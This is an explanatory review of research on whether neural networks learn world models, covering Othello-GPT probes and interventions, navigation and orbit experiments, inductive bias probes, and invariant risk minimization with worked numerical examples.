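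In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) separated the board from the rules by training networks on mixtures of games. One mixture combined ordinary Othello with a variant in which a move flips only the two outermost of the discs it traps, so the same sequence of moves can lead to two different boards. The network represented the board in nearly the same way in both games. Probes trained on one game worked nearly as well for editing this representation in the other game as probes trained on that game. A small circuit, mostly in the fourth and fifth layers, distinguished between the games.

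The researchers edited this circuit at points where the moves so far were legal in both games. Of the probability the network gave to next moves legal in only one of the games, 48% normally went to ordinary Othello's moves. Edits towards ordinary Othello raised this share to 68%, and edits towards the variant lowered it to 1%. The choice of rules is therefore another internal state that drives the output. The experiment does not show how the network stores either set of rules.

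Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, looked for signs of the rules in the original network. Linear probes could separate legal moves from illegal ones, and could also distinguish between playing on an occupied square, failing to trap a disc, and making a move that would be legal only for the opponent. Cao and colleagues did not test whether editing these signals changes the predictions so, as with the first board probes, their result shows that the information is present but not that the network uses it.

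### Many local rules

Othello's rule for flipping discs is the same everywhere on the board, but the network seems to compute its effects piece by piece. In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues' best guess is that the network uses many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board. They could not rule out that it also learned a single compact algorithm.

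*How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, a case study behind that work, describes one such rule. If the last move was A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, the network shifts its representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards belonging to the player who just moved. This is a reasonable guess because a disc placed on the edge often captures the discs next to it. But the rule ignores the colours of the discs on B4 and C4, so it is sometimes wrong, and later layers have to correct the mistake.

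Local rules also help the model predict legal moves from the board. Any of 1,036 patterns of discs can make a move legal. One example is a line of opposing discs with one's own disc at the far end. Lin and colleagues found individual neurons in layers 4 to 6 that detected 75% of these patterns almost perfectly. Other neurons responded mainly to how many moves the players had made. The move count is a useful shortcut because some squares, such as the corners, are never legal in the first few moves.

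Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, automated the search. They could describe 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5 fairly accurately with short decision trees (sequences of yes/no questions about the board). They then switched off the neurons for one pattern and measured the probability of the move that pattern makes legal. For squares away from the centre, the probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions where that pattern made the move legal, compared with 0.8% where a different pattern did. The neurons therefore have the specific effects their descriptions predict, but the network usually still gives the move some probability without them. Singh and colleagues conclude that they are missing other mechanisms.

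In replies to the 2024 post, commenters question whether a collection of local rules is an alternative to an algorithm. One points out that an ordinary program for finding legal moves also compiles to a long series of local checks, which could look like a mass of unrelated rules if a computer ran them in parallel. Another notes that a transformer can't compute the board by updating the finished board from the previous move, because each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed and the finished board comes too late. A game can have 60 moves and the network has only eight layers, so it needs shortcuts whether or not it has learned the general rule.

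The local rules may also have more in common than the term "bag" implies. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (Maar, 2025) describes flips using rules that share one template, in which a given number of one player's discs lie in a given direction before a disc of the other player. A short description can therefore generate many local rules. It is unclear from the evidence so far whether the network's own rules form such a systematic set or only cover the common cases.

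These findings do not weaken the evidence that the internal board drives the output, since some local rules help compute the board and others use it to predict moves, but they make it less clear what the network has learned about the game. Whether the rules form one coherent model depends on how they behave in unfamiliar situations. Other researchers have tested this with route planning and a method called an inductive bias probe.

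### A causal graph from attention

The editing experiments concern causes inside the network. In *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction*, Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues (2025) instead tried to recover a causal graph of the game's moves. They used attention, the mechanism that combines information from different positions in a transformer's input. For each move, the network calculates how much weight to give each earlier move.

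Their method compares attention to a linear structural causal model, in which each variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus noise. In matrix form, X = GX + U, where G contains the weights of the arrows and U the noise. Solving for X gives:

X = (I − G)⁻¹U

The matrix (I − G)⁻¹ gives the total influence, direct and indirect, of each variable on every later one. Rohekar and colleagues treat the last layer's rescaled attention weights as this matrix. For each game, they use it to calculate how strongly the moves would correlate, then build a separate graph by using independence tests to decide which arrows to keep, much as the PC algorithm does.

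In one example, Black's first move captures a disc, and Black's second move is legal only because that disc is now black. The recovered graph correctly has an arrow from Black's first move to Black's second. White's first move did not depend on Black's first move, and the graph has no arrow between them.

An Othello-GPT trained on championship games was tested on random games, which differ greatly from expert play. The network was more likely to predict a legal move when the independence tests gave clear results. Switching off the parts of the attention layer with the clearest graphs also did more harm than switching off those with the least clear graphs. The results were similar for a network trained on chess.

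This work addresses the claim about causes in the world more directly than the editing experiments do, but its evidence is weaker. Attention only reaches back to earlier moves, so the direction of every arrow is fixed in advance. Treating attention weights as causal influences is an assumption. An unfamiliar position might also both blur the attention weights and lead to illegal predictions, which would explain the link between clear graphs and legal moves. Rohekar and colleagues write that attention captures correlations, which support only the lowest level of Pearl's hierarchy, and that recovering causes from them takes further assumptions.

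### Other networks and games

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, including versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. With the full set of random games, every model predicted an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time. When they had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%, so accuracy on single moves doesn't guarantee accuracy on longer sequences.

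Yuan and Søgaard also found that the models' activations were often very similar after a simple linear mapping. They consider this stronger evidence for an internal board than the original probes. The similarity makes it less likely that the finding is a quirk of one network, but it can also arise because the models trained on the same games. The editing experiments are better evidence that the board affects the output.

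*MetaOthello* tested whether the network's representation of the board depends on the symbols used for the moves. Chawla and colleagues trained a network on ordinary Othello and on a copy of the game with the names of the squares shuffled. The network learned the same arrangement of directions for both versions, but rotated. The two sets of probe directions looked unrelated, with an average similarity of 0.03 on a scale where 1 means identical, but a single rotation of the space at each layer raised it to 0.98. The same procedure gave 0.68 for random directions.

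Researchers have found similar internal states in networks trained on other games. According to *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025), which extends this research to poker, linear probes can read the positions of pieces from networks trained on chess. Editing the represented positions predictably changes the networks' moves.

Full-sized language models are harder to test this way because there is rarely an agreed list of correct outputs to compare the edited model's outputs with. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses a direction in Claude 3 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model. The direction is active when the input mentions the Golden Gate Bridge, in any of many languages, or includes a picture of it. When researchers set the direction's activation to ten times its normal maximum, the model claimed to be the bridge.

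The Othello-GPT edits clearly show that an internal state affects the output. But Beckmann and Queloz describe a stricter standard for representation, under which the model must also use the state in a way that explains its success at a task. An extreme edit that makes a model produce nonsense is weak evidence of such use. The Othello-GPT edits come closer to meeting the standard because the edited model produces moves that are correct for a different board.

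### What an edited disc shows about causes

The experiments give strong evidence that the internal board is a cause of Othello-GPT's predictions, but only limited evidence that the network represents causes in the game.

If somebody turned the disc on D5 white on a real board, the legal moves would be B5, C4, D3, E6 and F5. A successful edit to the network's representation of D5 should produce the same moves. The network's step from board to legal moves therefore matches how the game works, even for interventions that no training game contained. This goes beyond knowing which moves tend to follow which others. However, the network can only give this answer after a researcher has edited its activations, because its input has no symbol for turning over a disc.

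Othello also lacks hidden confounders, the main difficulty in learning causes from passive data. The moves and the rules completely determine the board, and in the random games no hidden factor influences both a player's choice and what becomes legal afterwards. Each move is in effect a randomised experiment, so predicting what is legal after seeing a move is the same task as predicting what would be legal if somebody chose that move.

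These tasks have different answers in the beach example, and Othello-GPT's success does not show that a network could tell the tasks apart. Xun's small transformers often failed to distinguish them when prompts mixed observations with experiments.

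## One coherent model or many local rules

It is hard to tell whether Othello-GPT's many small rules add up to the rules of the game. Another approach is to check whether a network's predictions are consistent with a single world, without examining its internals. A network that has recovered the mechanism behind its data should still predict well after an unusual series of events, because the mechanism hasn't changed, but one that has only learned which events usually follow others may predict poorly.

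### Two tests of coherence

Suppose a street has four junctions, A, B, C and D, from west to east. A taxi starts at A and repeatedly drives one block east or west. A simple network predicts "east" for the first move, then always predicts the reverse of the previous move. All its predictions are legal, because the taxi can always go back the way it came, but the network doesn't record where the taxi is.

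Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, proposed two tests that would catch this network:

- Compression. A model should treat two sequences alike if they lead to the same state. "East" and "east, east, west" both end at B, so the same continuations are legal after each. The reversing network predicts west after the first and east after the second, so it fails.
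- Distinction. A model should tell two sequences apart if they lead to different states. "East" ends at B and "east, east" ends at C. Driving two more blocks east is legal from B but impossible from C. The reversing network makes the same predictions after both, so it fails again.

B and C have the same legal next moves, so no test of single moves can tell them apart. Vafa and colleagues prove that a model that always identifies the exact set of legal next moves has recovered the rules. But a model can be right almost every time and have recovered very little of them. They describe a version of Connect-4 with 1,000 rows, in which play continues until the board is full. A program that picks one of the seven columns at random, without checking the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

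For each pair of states, the distinction test uses the shortest continuations that are legal from the first state but not the second. Recall is the share of these that the model also allows from only the first state. Precision is the share of the differences in the model's predictions that are real. The compression test uses only precision, since any difference between two routes to the same state is an error. A model counts as allowing a continuation if it gives every step a probability above 1%.

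### Taxi routes in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues took the start and end points of real taxi rides and generated turn-by-turn directions on a map with 4,580 intersections. One set followed the shortest routes, another followed slightly varied versions of them, and a third followed random routes. They trained transformers on each set to predict the next turn. The table shows results, in percent, for the transformers trained on the shortest and random routes.

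| Measure | Shortest routes | Random routes |
|---|---|---|
| Top prediction is a legal turn | 100 | 100 |
| Probe identifies the current intersection | 91 | 99 |
| Compression precision | 10 | 50 |
| Distinction precision | 35 | 99 |
| Distinction recall | 20 | 100 |
| Legal routes without detours | 99 | 99 |
| Legal routes, 1% chance of a detour per turn | 69 | 99 |
| Legal routes, 10% chance | 8 | 100 |
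| Legal routes, 75% chance | 0 | 74 |

The first network found the true shortest path for 97% of trips between new pairs of points, which is excellent by ordinary standards. The researchers then added detours by sometimes replacing the network's chosen turn with a random legal one that still left a route to the destination. Each detour is an intervention in Pearl's sense.

The shortest routes average about 40 turns, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, about a third of them would include at least one. About a third of the routes also failed, so a single detour was apparently enough to make almost any route fail.

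Random training routes helped a great deal. Similarly, of the two Othello networks from the original study, the one trained on random games did well on both coherence tests, and the one trained on championship games did poorly on both. In MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding*, Vafa explains the Othello result by noting that random players make bad moves that champions would avoid. The results can also be read causally. On the shortest routes, every turn depends on the destination, so a network can do well by learning which turns go with which trips. Random turns, like random moves in Othello, are closer to a randomised experiment.

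The distinction scores are somewhat unfair to the first network, because the test would penalize even a perfect predictor of shortest routes for giving almost no probability to a legal but pointless loop. The detour results are harder to excuse, since anyone with a correct map could find a new route.

The researchers also tried to draw the map implied by the random-route network's directions. Their method used only real streets unless the directions forced it to add others. The resulting map included streets labelled north-west that run east, and many that would need flyovers. When the researchers added random errors to correct directions at the network's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so the network's mistakes were not just occasional random errors.

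This strange map came from the more robust of the two networks in the table, which had no trouble when one turn in ten was random. MIT overstates the result when it reports that detours caused all the navigation models to fail. A network can have an incoherent map by a strict standard and still navigate well despite most disturbances.

### Planetary orbits and the inductive bias probe

A model might predict well and still have learned nothing that carries over to a new task. Kepler could predict the planets' positions from the shapes of their orbits, but Newton's laws also explained the orbits and applied to other problems. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a transformer trained on orbits had learned Newton's laws.

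Their method, the inductive bias probe, tests how a network extrapolates from a little new data. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to prefer some extrapolations over others when the data allow several. The researchers choose a candidate world model, which assigns a state to each input. They generate many small datasets in which the output depends only on the state, and fine-tune a separate copy of the network on each. If the network has learned the world model, its predictions for new inputs should also depend only on the state.

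On the four-junction street, a dataset might assign 1 to A and C and 0 to B and D. After training on the example "east → 0", a network that tracks the junctions should also give 0 for "east, east, west". For outputs of 0 or 1, Vafa and colleagues define two scores:

R-IB = P(m(x) = m(x′) | same state)

D-IB = 1 − P(m(x) = m(x′) | different states)

Here m is the fine-tuned network, x and x′ are two inputs, and the probabilities are averages over many datasets. R-IB measures whether the network respects states, and D-IB measures whether it distinguishes them. The researchers rescale the published scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. For continuous outputs, they compare the network with an "oracle", a simple learner that receives the true state.

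The orbit network had 109 million parameters and trained on 10 million simulated sequences of positions, each from a different solar system. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. When it predicted one step ahead, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming the planet stays where it is.

Under Newton's laws, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers fine-tuned the network on 100 small datasets whose outputs were simple functions of this state. The network often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in similar states.

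They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force between a planet and its sun, which Newton's law gives as F = G m₁m₂/r². To find out what law the network's answers followed, they used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). Three of the five did not include the distance r. When they applied the same procedure to the oracle's predictions, it recovered Newton's law every time.

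Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network extrapolates as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the network had not learned Newton's law. The five samples were drawn at random from one test set, and a single fine-tuned network apparently made all the predictions. If no simple formula fits those predictions, symbolic regression can return a different, poorly fitting formula for each sample even if the network computes every prediction the same way.

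### Streets and boards under the probe

The researchers applied the probe to a street like the toy one, with two to five positions. Networks generally did worse as the number of positions grew. With five positions, every network's top prediction was always a legal move, but the transformer scored only 0.48 for respecting states and 0.68 for distinguishing them. An LSTM, an older type of network that updates a running memory at each step, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

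In Othello, the trained transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62. A transformer with no earlier training on the game scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict moves had not helped by this measure. The networks were more likely to confuse two boards if both allowed the same next moves. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to output the whole board, it often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves, so it had lost some of the information that its training task didn't require.

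Another of their results suggests that the Othello scores understate what the transformer had learned. They fine-tuned networks to judge which colour had more discs, a task that requires information about the board. The transformer already trained on Othello moves was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the one without that training, so learning moves had taught it something useful about the board. The probe instead gives boards random labels, so a learner that expects similar boards to have similar labels, which is normally sensible, loses points for failing to distinguish them. Still, across the five types of network, better probe scores went with better performance on three such fine-tuning tasks.

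### Changing the training set-up

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, asked why the orbit network had failed to learn Newton's laws. They changed three assumptions built into the training:

- Space is smooth. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 symbols, with nothing to indicate that neighbouring symbols stood for neighbouring places. Even after training, the best linear reading of positions from its symbols had an R² of only 0.86. Liu and colleagues used ordinary continuous numbers instead. (Using fewer symbols also helped.)
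- Small errors should not grow. With continuous numbers, a network's errors accumulated until its planets fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training mostly fixed this.
- Only the recent past matters. The original network could use a long history of positions. Newton's laws need only the current position and velocity, which two successive positions approximately supply, so the researchers limited the network to two.

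The first two changes improved the predictions but did not produce Newton's mechanics. When the network was given 100 past positions, a linear probe could read the ellipse's dimensions from the activations almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998), but the force less well (about 0.9). When the network was given only two, the probe read the force better than the dimensions, with an R² of about 0.999 for the force. Liu and colleagues call the first network Keplerian and the second Newtonian.

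So forces did appear, but partly because the researchers had removed the alternative. For a short time step Δt, a planet's next position is approximately

next = 2 × current − previous + acceleration × Δt²

A network that receives only the last two positions must compute the acceleration to predict the next one. Acceleration is proportional to force, so subtracting the three positions from one another recovers the force in each direction. This makes it unsurprising that a probe could find the force. The network still had to learn how acceleration depends on position, because nobody built in the inverse-square law.

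Their problem was also easier because the sun's mass was the same in all their simulations. In the original study, the mass varied between systems and the network had to infer it from the orbit, which cannot be done from two positions alone.

Fitting an ellipse was an excellent way for the Keplerian network to predict, because planets in both studies' simulations don't pull on one another and every orbit is an ellipse. The network with a long history predicted distant positions better because it was less sensitive to noise. If something knocked the planet off course, an ellipse fitted to the old positions would be wrong, while a method based on force could continue from the new position and velocity. Liu and colleagues suspect that only force-based models can handle situations far outside their training data, but this is speculation.

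Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, propose instead that fine-tuning destroyed knowledge the network already had. They trained a similar orbit network, froze it and used a linear probe to read the force. On 50 sets of unfamiliar systems, the probe's readings had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.45 for a probe on the raw positions. After full fine-tuning, the network's own force predictions had a correlation of only 0.05. A formula fitted to the probe's readings contained a 1/r² term, but also a term that doesn't belong in Newton's law.

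Internò and colleagues attribute the damage to fine-tuning data in which every star had the same mass, which made the network more likely to discard information about speed and distance. This could explain the original study's small test on our own solar system, but not the strange formulas, which came from a larger test with stars of many masses. And even if a probe can read the force accurately from the network, the network may not use it to predict anything. Their general point about fine-tuning is still a good one. Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it was. In a simulation of a supernova, it cut the error in estimating energy from 140% to 18%, even though the original network had predicted the explosion badly.

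The two replies make it hard to argue that transformers cannot learn a mechanism like Newton's. The LSTM scored better on the street, so the type of network matters somewhat. But the taxi results changed with the training routes, and the orbit results with the form of the input and the length of the history.

The training objective matters too. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, trained transformers on street networks to predict several steps ahead. This made the internal states for routes with a shared future more alike, as the compression test requires, but it also encouraged illegal shortcuts. In a minimal example with two separate routes to one destination, the model strengthened a jump from the start of one route to the middle of the other, which no training route contained. An added penalty,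 which kept the predicted internal states close to those the model later reached, reduced the shortcuts and made the model more robust to disturbances.

This is only partly reassuring. Liu and colleagues knew what law they were looking for and limited the model's history to two positions to suit it. Nobody has a comparable method for medicine or economics, and a language model limited to its last two words would be useless. Training for prediction favours whatever predicts best on the training data, which for the orbits was the ellipse.

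### From small networks to large models

The taxi and orbit networks were each trained on only one kind of data. A large language model is also trained on street directions, physics textbooks and descriptions of experiments, so it doesn't have to rediscover gravity from lists of coordinates. The small networks are therefore good evidence about what prediction alone teaches from a given dataset, but poor evidence about what a large model knows. They do show that a network can make near-perfect predictions with an incoherent model of the world.

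A model that can state a law may also fail to recognize that it applies. In one test from the orbit study, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro received a planet's positions and ten values of the force on it, and had to predict the remaining values. The prompt mentioned an orbiting planet but did not say that the values were forces. Most of the predictions were poor, although all three models could surely have stated Newton's law. The test covered only five solar systems and used models from 2025.

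In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested models on a hidden map that no training text could have contained. They arranged unrelated words on a line or a grid, then wrote out a long walk between neighbouring words. They followed the walk with examples of a rule, such as always moving two squares down, and the model had to apply the rule to a new word.

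In smaller open models, the activations for the words came to reflect the layout of the map, but the models mostly failed to use it. When the walk appeared in the user's message, they struggled even to name a legal next word in their reply. Yet their internal maps were about as good as when they simply continued the walk. Unlike Othello-GPT's internal board, these maps seemed to have little influence on the answers.

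The reasoning models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had some success with lines, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. When the prompt gave the coordinates of every word, Gemini got nearly everything right, so it could follow the rule, and its main difficulty was building a usable map from the walk.

Later in 2026, Menaged, Lior and colleagues let language models investigate a hidden system of states by asking questions about it (*Can LLM Agents Infer World Models?*). The system was the same kind of world as the taxi map, but here the models could choose their evidence. They sometimes made substantial discoveries, but were far less reliable and efficient than standard algorithms for the task.

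Current models can also write their world model as a program, which people can inspect in full. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) tested this with five language models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Of the 135 game programs they wrote, 134 passed the validity checks, but only 28 exactly matched the reference. The average score was 0.37, where 1 is a perfect match. The most common error was adding structure that the reference didn't have. Some of the extra structure may be harmless, since a program can store one position under two names and still treat both correctly, but the programs did not all describe the same world.

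A system can do very well with an incomplete model. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of games whose rules players must work out for themselves. *Tycho* (2026), which uses programs as world models, cites other systems' scores on the public games, which were 98.97 in July 2026 and 100 in September. These systems must have learned a great deal about how the games work, but winning doesn't require knowing what every possible move would do.

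*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) proposes a test that would be more informative about whether an AI has learned one coherent model or many local rules. An agent first explores an environment without a goal or reward, then has to predict, plan or detect changes in an altered version of it. The test scores only behaviour, so it avoids the disputes over probes and fine-tuning. It is also harder to pass by learning only the part of the world that one task requires.

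## Features that stay predictive when conditions change: invariant risk minimization

The temperature forecaster in the beach town stays accurate when the council guarantees ice cream sales, and the sales forecaster does not. Someone who knows the causal graph can tell in advance which one to trust. A learner usually has only data, but the data often come from several places or periods. If a feature predicts the target differently across them, the learner has a reason not to rely on it. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) uses this idea to train neural networks.

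### Invariant causal prediction

The idea comes from statistics. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) uses a property of structural causal models: if we predict a variable from all its direct causes, the relation stays the same under any intervention that doesn't change how those causes determine it.

They turn this property into a way of finding causes. The data must come in groups, called environments, such as different years or different experiments. The method has three steps:

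- List every possible set of predictors, including the empty set.
- Test whether each set has the same relation to the target in every environment, and discard those that don't.
- Report only the variables that appear in all the remaining sets.

Suppose one environment is the beach's old records, in which half of all days are hot, and the other is a warmer decade in which 90% are. With no predictors, the forecast is the average drowning rate, which rises from 0.06 to 0.092, so the empty set fails. Sales alone also fail, because the drowning rate on days without sales rises from 0.036 to 0.075. Temperature alone passes, because the drowning rates on hot days and on cool days are the same in both environments. Temperature and sales together also pass, because sales add no information beyond what temperature provides. Only temperature appears in both sets that pass, so the method reports temperature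 as a cause.

If the second environment is instead a period of guaranteed ice cream sales, the average drowning rate stays at 0.06, so the empty set passes and the method reports no causes. The method is designed to limit false positives. With a 5% significance level, there is at least a 95% chance that every variable it reports is a direct cause, provided its assumptions hold. The researcher doesn't need to know which variables changed between environments, but the rule that determines the target must stay the same. The main results also assume linear effects and no hidden confounders of the target.

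Peters and colleagues tried the method on data from gene-knockout experiments. One gene's activity varied more when researchers had disabled other genes than when they had not. The difference was no longer significant once the analysis accounted for a second gene's activity, which made the second gene a plausible cause of the first gene's activity.

The method is much less practical for images or text. The number of possible sets of variables doubles with each added variable, so 30 variables give more than a billion sets. The variables also have to be meaningful. A photograph consists of hundreds of thousands of pixels, and no set of them causes it to be a photograph of a cow.

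### A cause and an effect as predictors

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, set out to adapt the idea to neural networks. Their motivating case is a network that learns to recognise cows by the green pasture behind them, and then fails on cows standing on a beach. They explain the problem with three variables:

- X1 = noise with variance s
- Y = X1 + noise with variance s
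- X2 = Y + noise with variance 1

The noises are independent and average zero. For example, let Y be a river's height above its normal level in a town, X1 the same measure upstream a few hours earlier, and X2 the reading of an imperfect gauge in the town. X1 causes Y, and Y causes X2. The task is to predict Y from X1 and X2, and s differs between environments.

Least squares, the standard way to fit a linear prediction, gives

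prediction = X1 × 1/(1 + s) + X2 × s/(1 + s)

X1 differs from Y by an error with variance s, and X2 differs from Y by an error with variance 1. The best combination of the two gives more weight to the more accurate one. In the environment where s = 1, both weights are 0.5, but where s = 4, X1 has a weight of 0.2 and X2 has a weight of 0.8. The best weight also changes when X2 is used alone, from 0.67 to 0.89, but it stays at 1 when X1 is used alone.

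Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization, pools the data and minimizes the average error. With equal amounts of data from the two environments, it gives X1 a weight of 0.29 and X2 a weight of 0.71. The table shows the average squared error of this pooled predictor and of X1 alone, including in a new environment where s = 0.1.

| Predictor | s = 1 | s = 4 | New environment, s = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
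| Pooled | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| X1 alone | 1.00 | 4.00 | 0.10 |

The pooled predictor is much better in both training environments but five times worse in the new one. Arjovsky and colleagues also consider an intervention that sets X2 to a million. If the gauge jammed at that reading, the pooled prediction would be about 714,000, while the prediction from X1 wouldn't change. Relying only on the cause therefore protects against unlimited errors but is less accurate while the gauge works, so a town that maintains its gauge well would be right to use it.

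Invariant causal prediction can't find X1 here because it requires the prediction errors to have the same distribution in every environment, and the variance of Y's noise changes from 1 to 4. IRM requires only that the average value of Y for given features stay the same, so the spread around that average may change.

### The two-level objective

IRM splits a predictor into two parts. A representation Φ turns the input into features, and a classifier w turns the features into a prediction. The full objective is

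minimise over Φ and w: Σ_e R^e(w ∘ Φ)

subject to: w minimises R^e(w̄ ∘ Φ) over all classifiers w̄, for every training environment e

Here R^e is the average loss in environment e, w ∘ Φ means applying Φ and then w, and w̄ is any classifier that could replace w. The sum runs over the training environments. The constraint requires the same classifier w to be the best possible for the features Φ in each environment separately.

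In the river example, a representation that keeps both X1 and X2 violates the constraint because the best weights differ between environments. Keeping only X1 satisfies it with w = 1. Discarding both and always predicting 0 also satisfies it, but with a larger loss, so the objective favours keeping X1.

This problem has two levels, since checking the constraint requires solving another minimisation for each environment. That is too slow for a neural network, so Arjovsky and colleagues use a practical version:

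minimise over Φ: Σ_e [ R^e(Φ) + λ × ‖∇_{w|w=1.0} R^e(w · Φ)‖² ]

Φ now outputs the prediction itself, and w is a single number fixed at 1.0 that multiplies it. The symbol ∇ is the gradient, or how fast the loss in environment e would change if w moved slightly away from 1.0. If the gradient is zero in every environment, scaling all the predictions slightly up or down would not lower the loss in any of them. λ sets the weight of this penalty, and λ = 0 gives ordinary training.

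The pooled river predictor would do best if its predictions were about 15% smaller at s = 1 and 5% larger at s = 4, so it has a penalty in both environments, while the prediction from X1 alone has none.

### Coloured digits

Arjovsky and colleagues tested the practical version on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They labelled the digits 0 to 4 as one class and 5 to 9 as the other, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so a classifier using only a digit's shape could be at most 75% accurate. They also coloured each digit red or green. The colour matched the label in 80% of images in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test environment. The table shows accuracy in percent.

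| Method | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| IRM | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5 | 73.0 |
| Best possible without colour | 75 | 75 |

The network trained in the ordinary way relied mostly on colour, which was the better predictor until its relationship to the label reversed. The network trained with IRM performed nearly as well as the one that never saw any colours.

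The comparison was not quite fair. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that Arjovsky and colleagues chose settings such as λ partly by accuracy in the test environment, but chose those for ordinary training arbitrarily. In a real application, developers don't have labelled data from the conditions the system will meet later.

### How many environments?

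Two environments were enough for the digits, which had one misleading feature. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) ask what happens when there are more misleading features. In their model, some features relate to the label in the same way in every environment, while d others relate to it in ways that vary between environments. The input is a mixture of all these features, and there is unlimited data from each environment.

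When the mixture and the representation are linear, IRM recovers the best invariant predictor if there are more than d training environments, apart from some degenerate cases. With d or fewer environments that are sufficiently different from one another, a predictor that uses the varying features can satisfy the constraint with a lower loss than the best invariant predictor, so IRM selects the wrong predictor.

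For example, suppose a grassy background predicts a cow with strength 2 in one country and 1 in another, while a fence predicts a cow with strength 1 in the first country and 2 in the second. Each clue's strength varies, but their combined strength is 3 in both countries, so the combination looks invariant. A third country where both clues have strength 1 would show that the combination varies too. Photographs may have thousands of such incidental features, but few datasets come from thousands of distinct environments.

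The result for nonlinear networks is more pessimistic. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that ignores the varying features on inputs resembling the training data but uses them on all other inputs, as an ordinarily trained predictor would. Its penalty is almost zero because it behaves invariantly on all but a tiny fraction of the training examples. But in a sufficiently different environment, it gives the same answers as the ordinarily trained predictor on nearly every input. If the correlations reverse strongly enough, it is wrong almost every time. Training environments that covered the full range of conditions would prevent this, but Rosenfeld and colleagues expect ordinary training to work just as well in that case.

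Their proof shows that such a predictor exists and scores well, but not that training would find it. Kamath and colleagues add that the proof depends on training environments that barely overlap, which lets a network in effect memorise them. The theorem therefore rules out a general guarantee, but it doesn't show that IRM usually fails.

One way to regain a guarantee is to assume more about the data. In *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2021) first recover the hidden variables behind the input, then identify which of them directly cause the target. They prove that this works for nonlinear data if, among other conditions, there are no unobserved confounders and the hidden variables follow a broad family of distributions. However, a user can't easily check that photographs or conversations satisfy these conditions.

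### Whether the penalty measures invariance

Kamath and colleagues found that the practical version has a problem that unlimited data and more environments don't solve. They reduce the coloured digits to two signals, X1 and X2. The label Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. X1 represents shape and has the wrong sign 10% of the time in every environment. X2 represents colour and has the wrong sign 20% of the time in one training environment, 25% in the other and 90% in the test environment. The table gives each predictor's loss, which is half the average squared error.

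| Predictor | Training, X2 wrong 20% | Training, X2 wrong 25% | Test, X2 wrong 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM objective | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Practical version, very large λ | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The full objective does what its designers intended, but the practical version relies on X2 even more than ordinary training does. Its penalty measures only whether scaling all predictions up or down together would improve them. When both signals are +1, the practical version predicts 0.96, while the true average of Y is 0.95 in one training environment and 0.93 in the other. When X1 is +1 and X2 is −1, it predicts 0.29, while the true averages are 0.38 and 0.50. The predictions are too far from zero when the signals agree and too close to zero when they conflict, and these errors cancel out in the scaling test, so the penalty is zero. Adding any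 number of training environments in which X2 is wrong less than 28% of the time would not change the result.

Neural networks trained on the corresponding images failed less severely. IRM and ordinary training had about the same test loss, and IRM still did clearly better than ordinary training on the original coloured digits. Kamath and colleagues also show that exact invariance is fragile when data are limited, because small chance differences between samples can leave no invariant predictor except one that always outputs 0.

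Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2022) respond in *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* by adding a second penalty, on the variance of the loss between environments. This penalizes the misleading predictor, whose loss differs between the two training environments, but not the full objective's predictor, whose loss is the same in both. They prove that in the two-signal problem the two penalties together allow only truly invariant predictors. They also adjust the balance between accuracy and the penalties during training, instead of fixing λ in advance.

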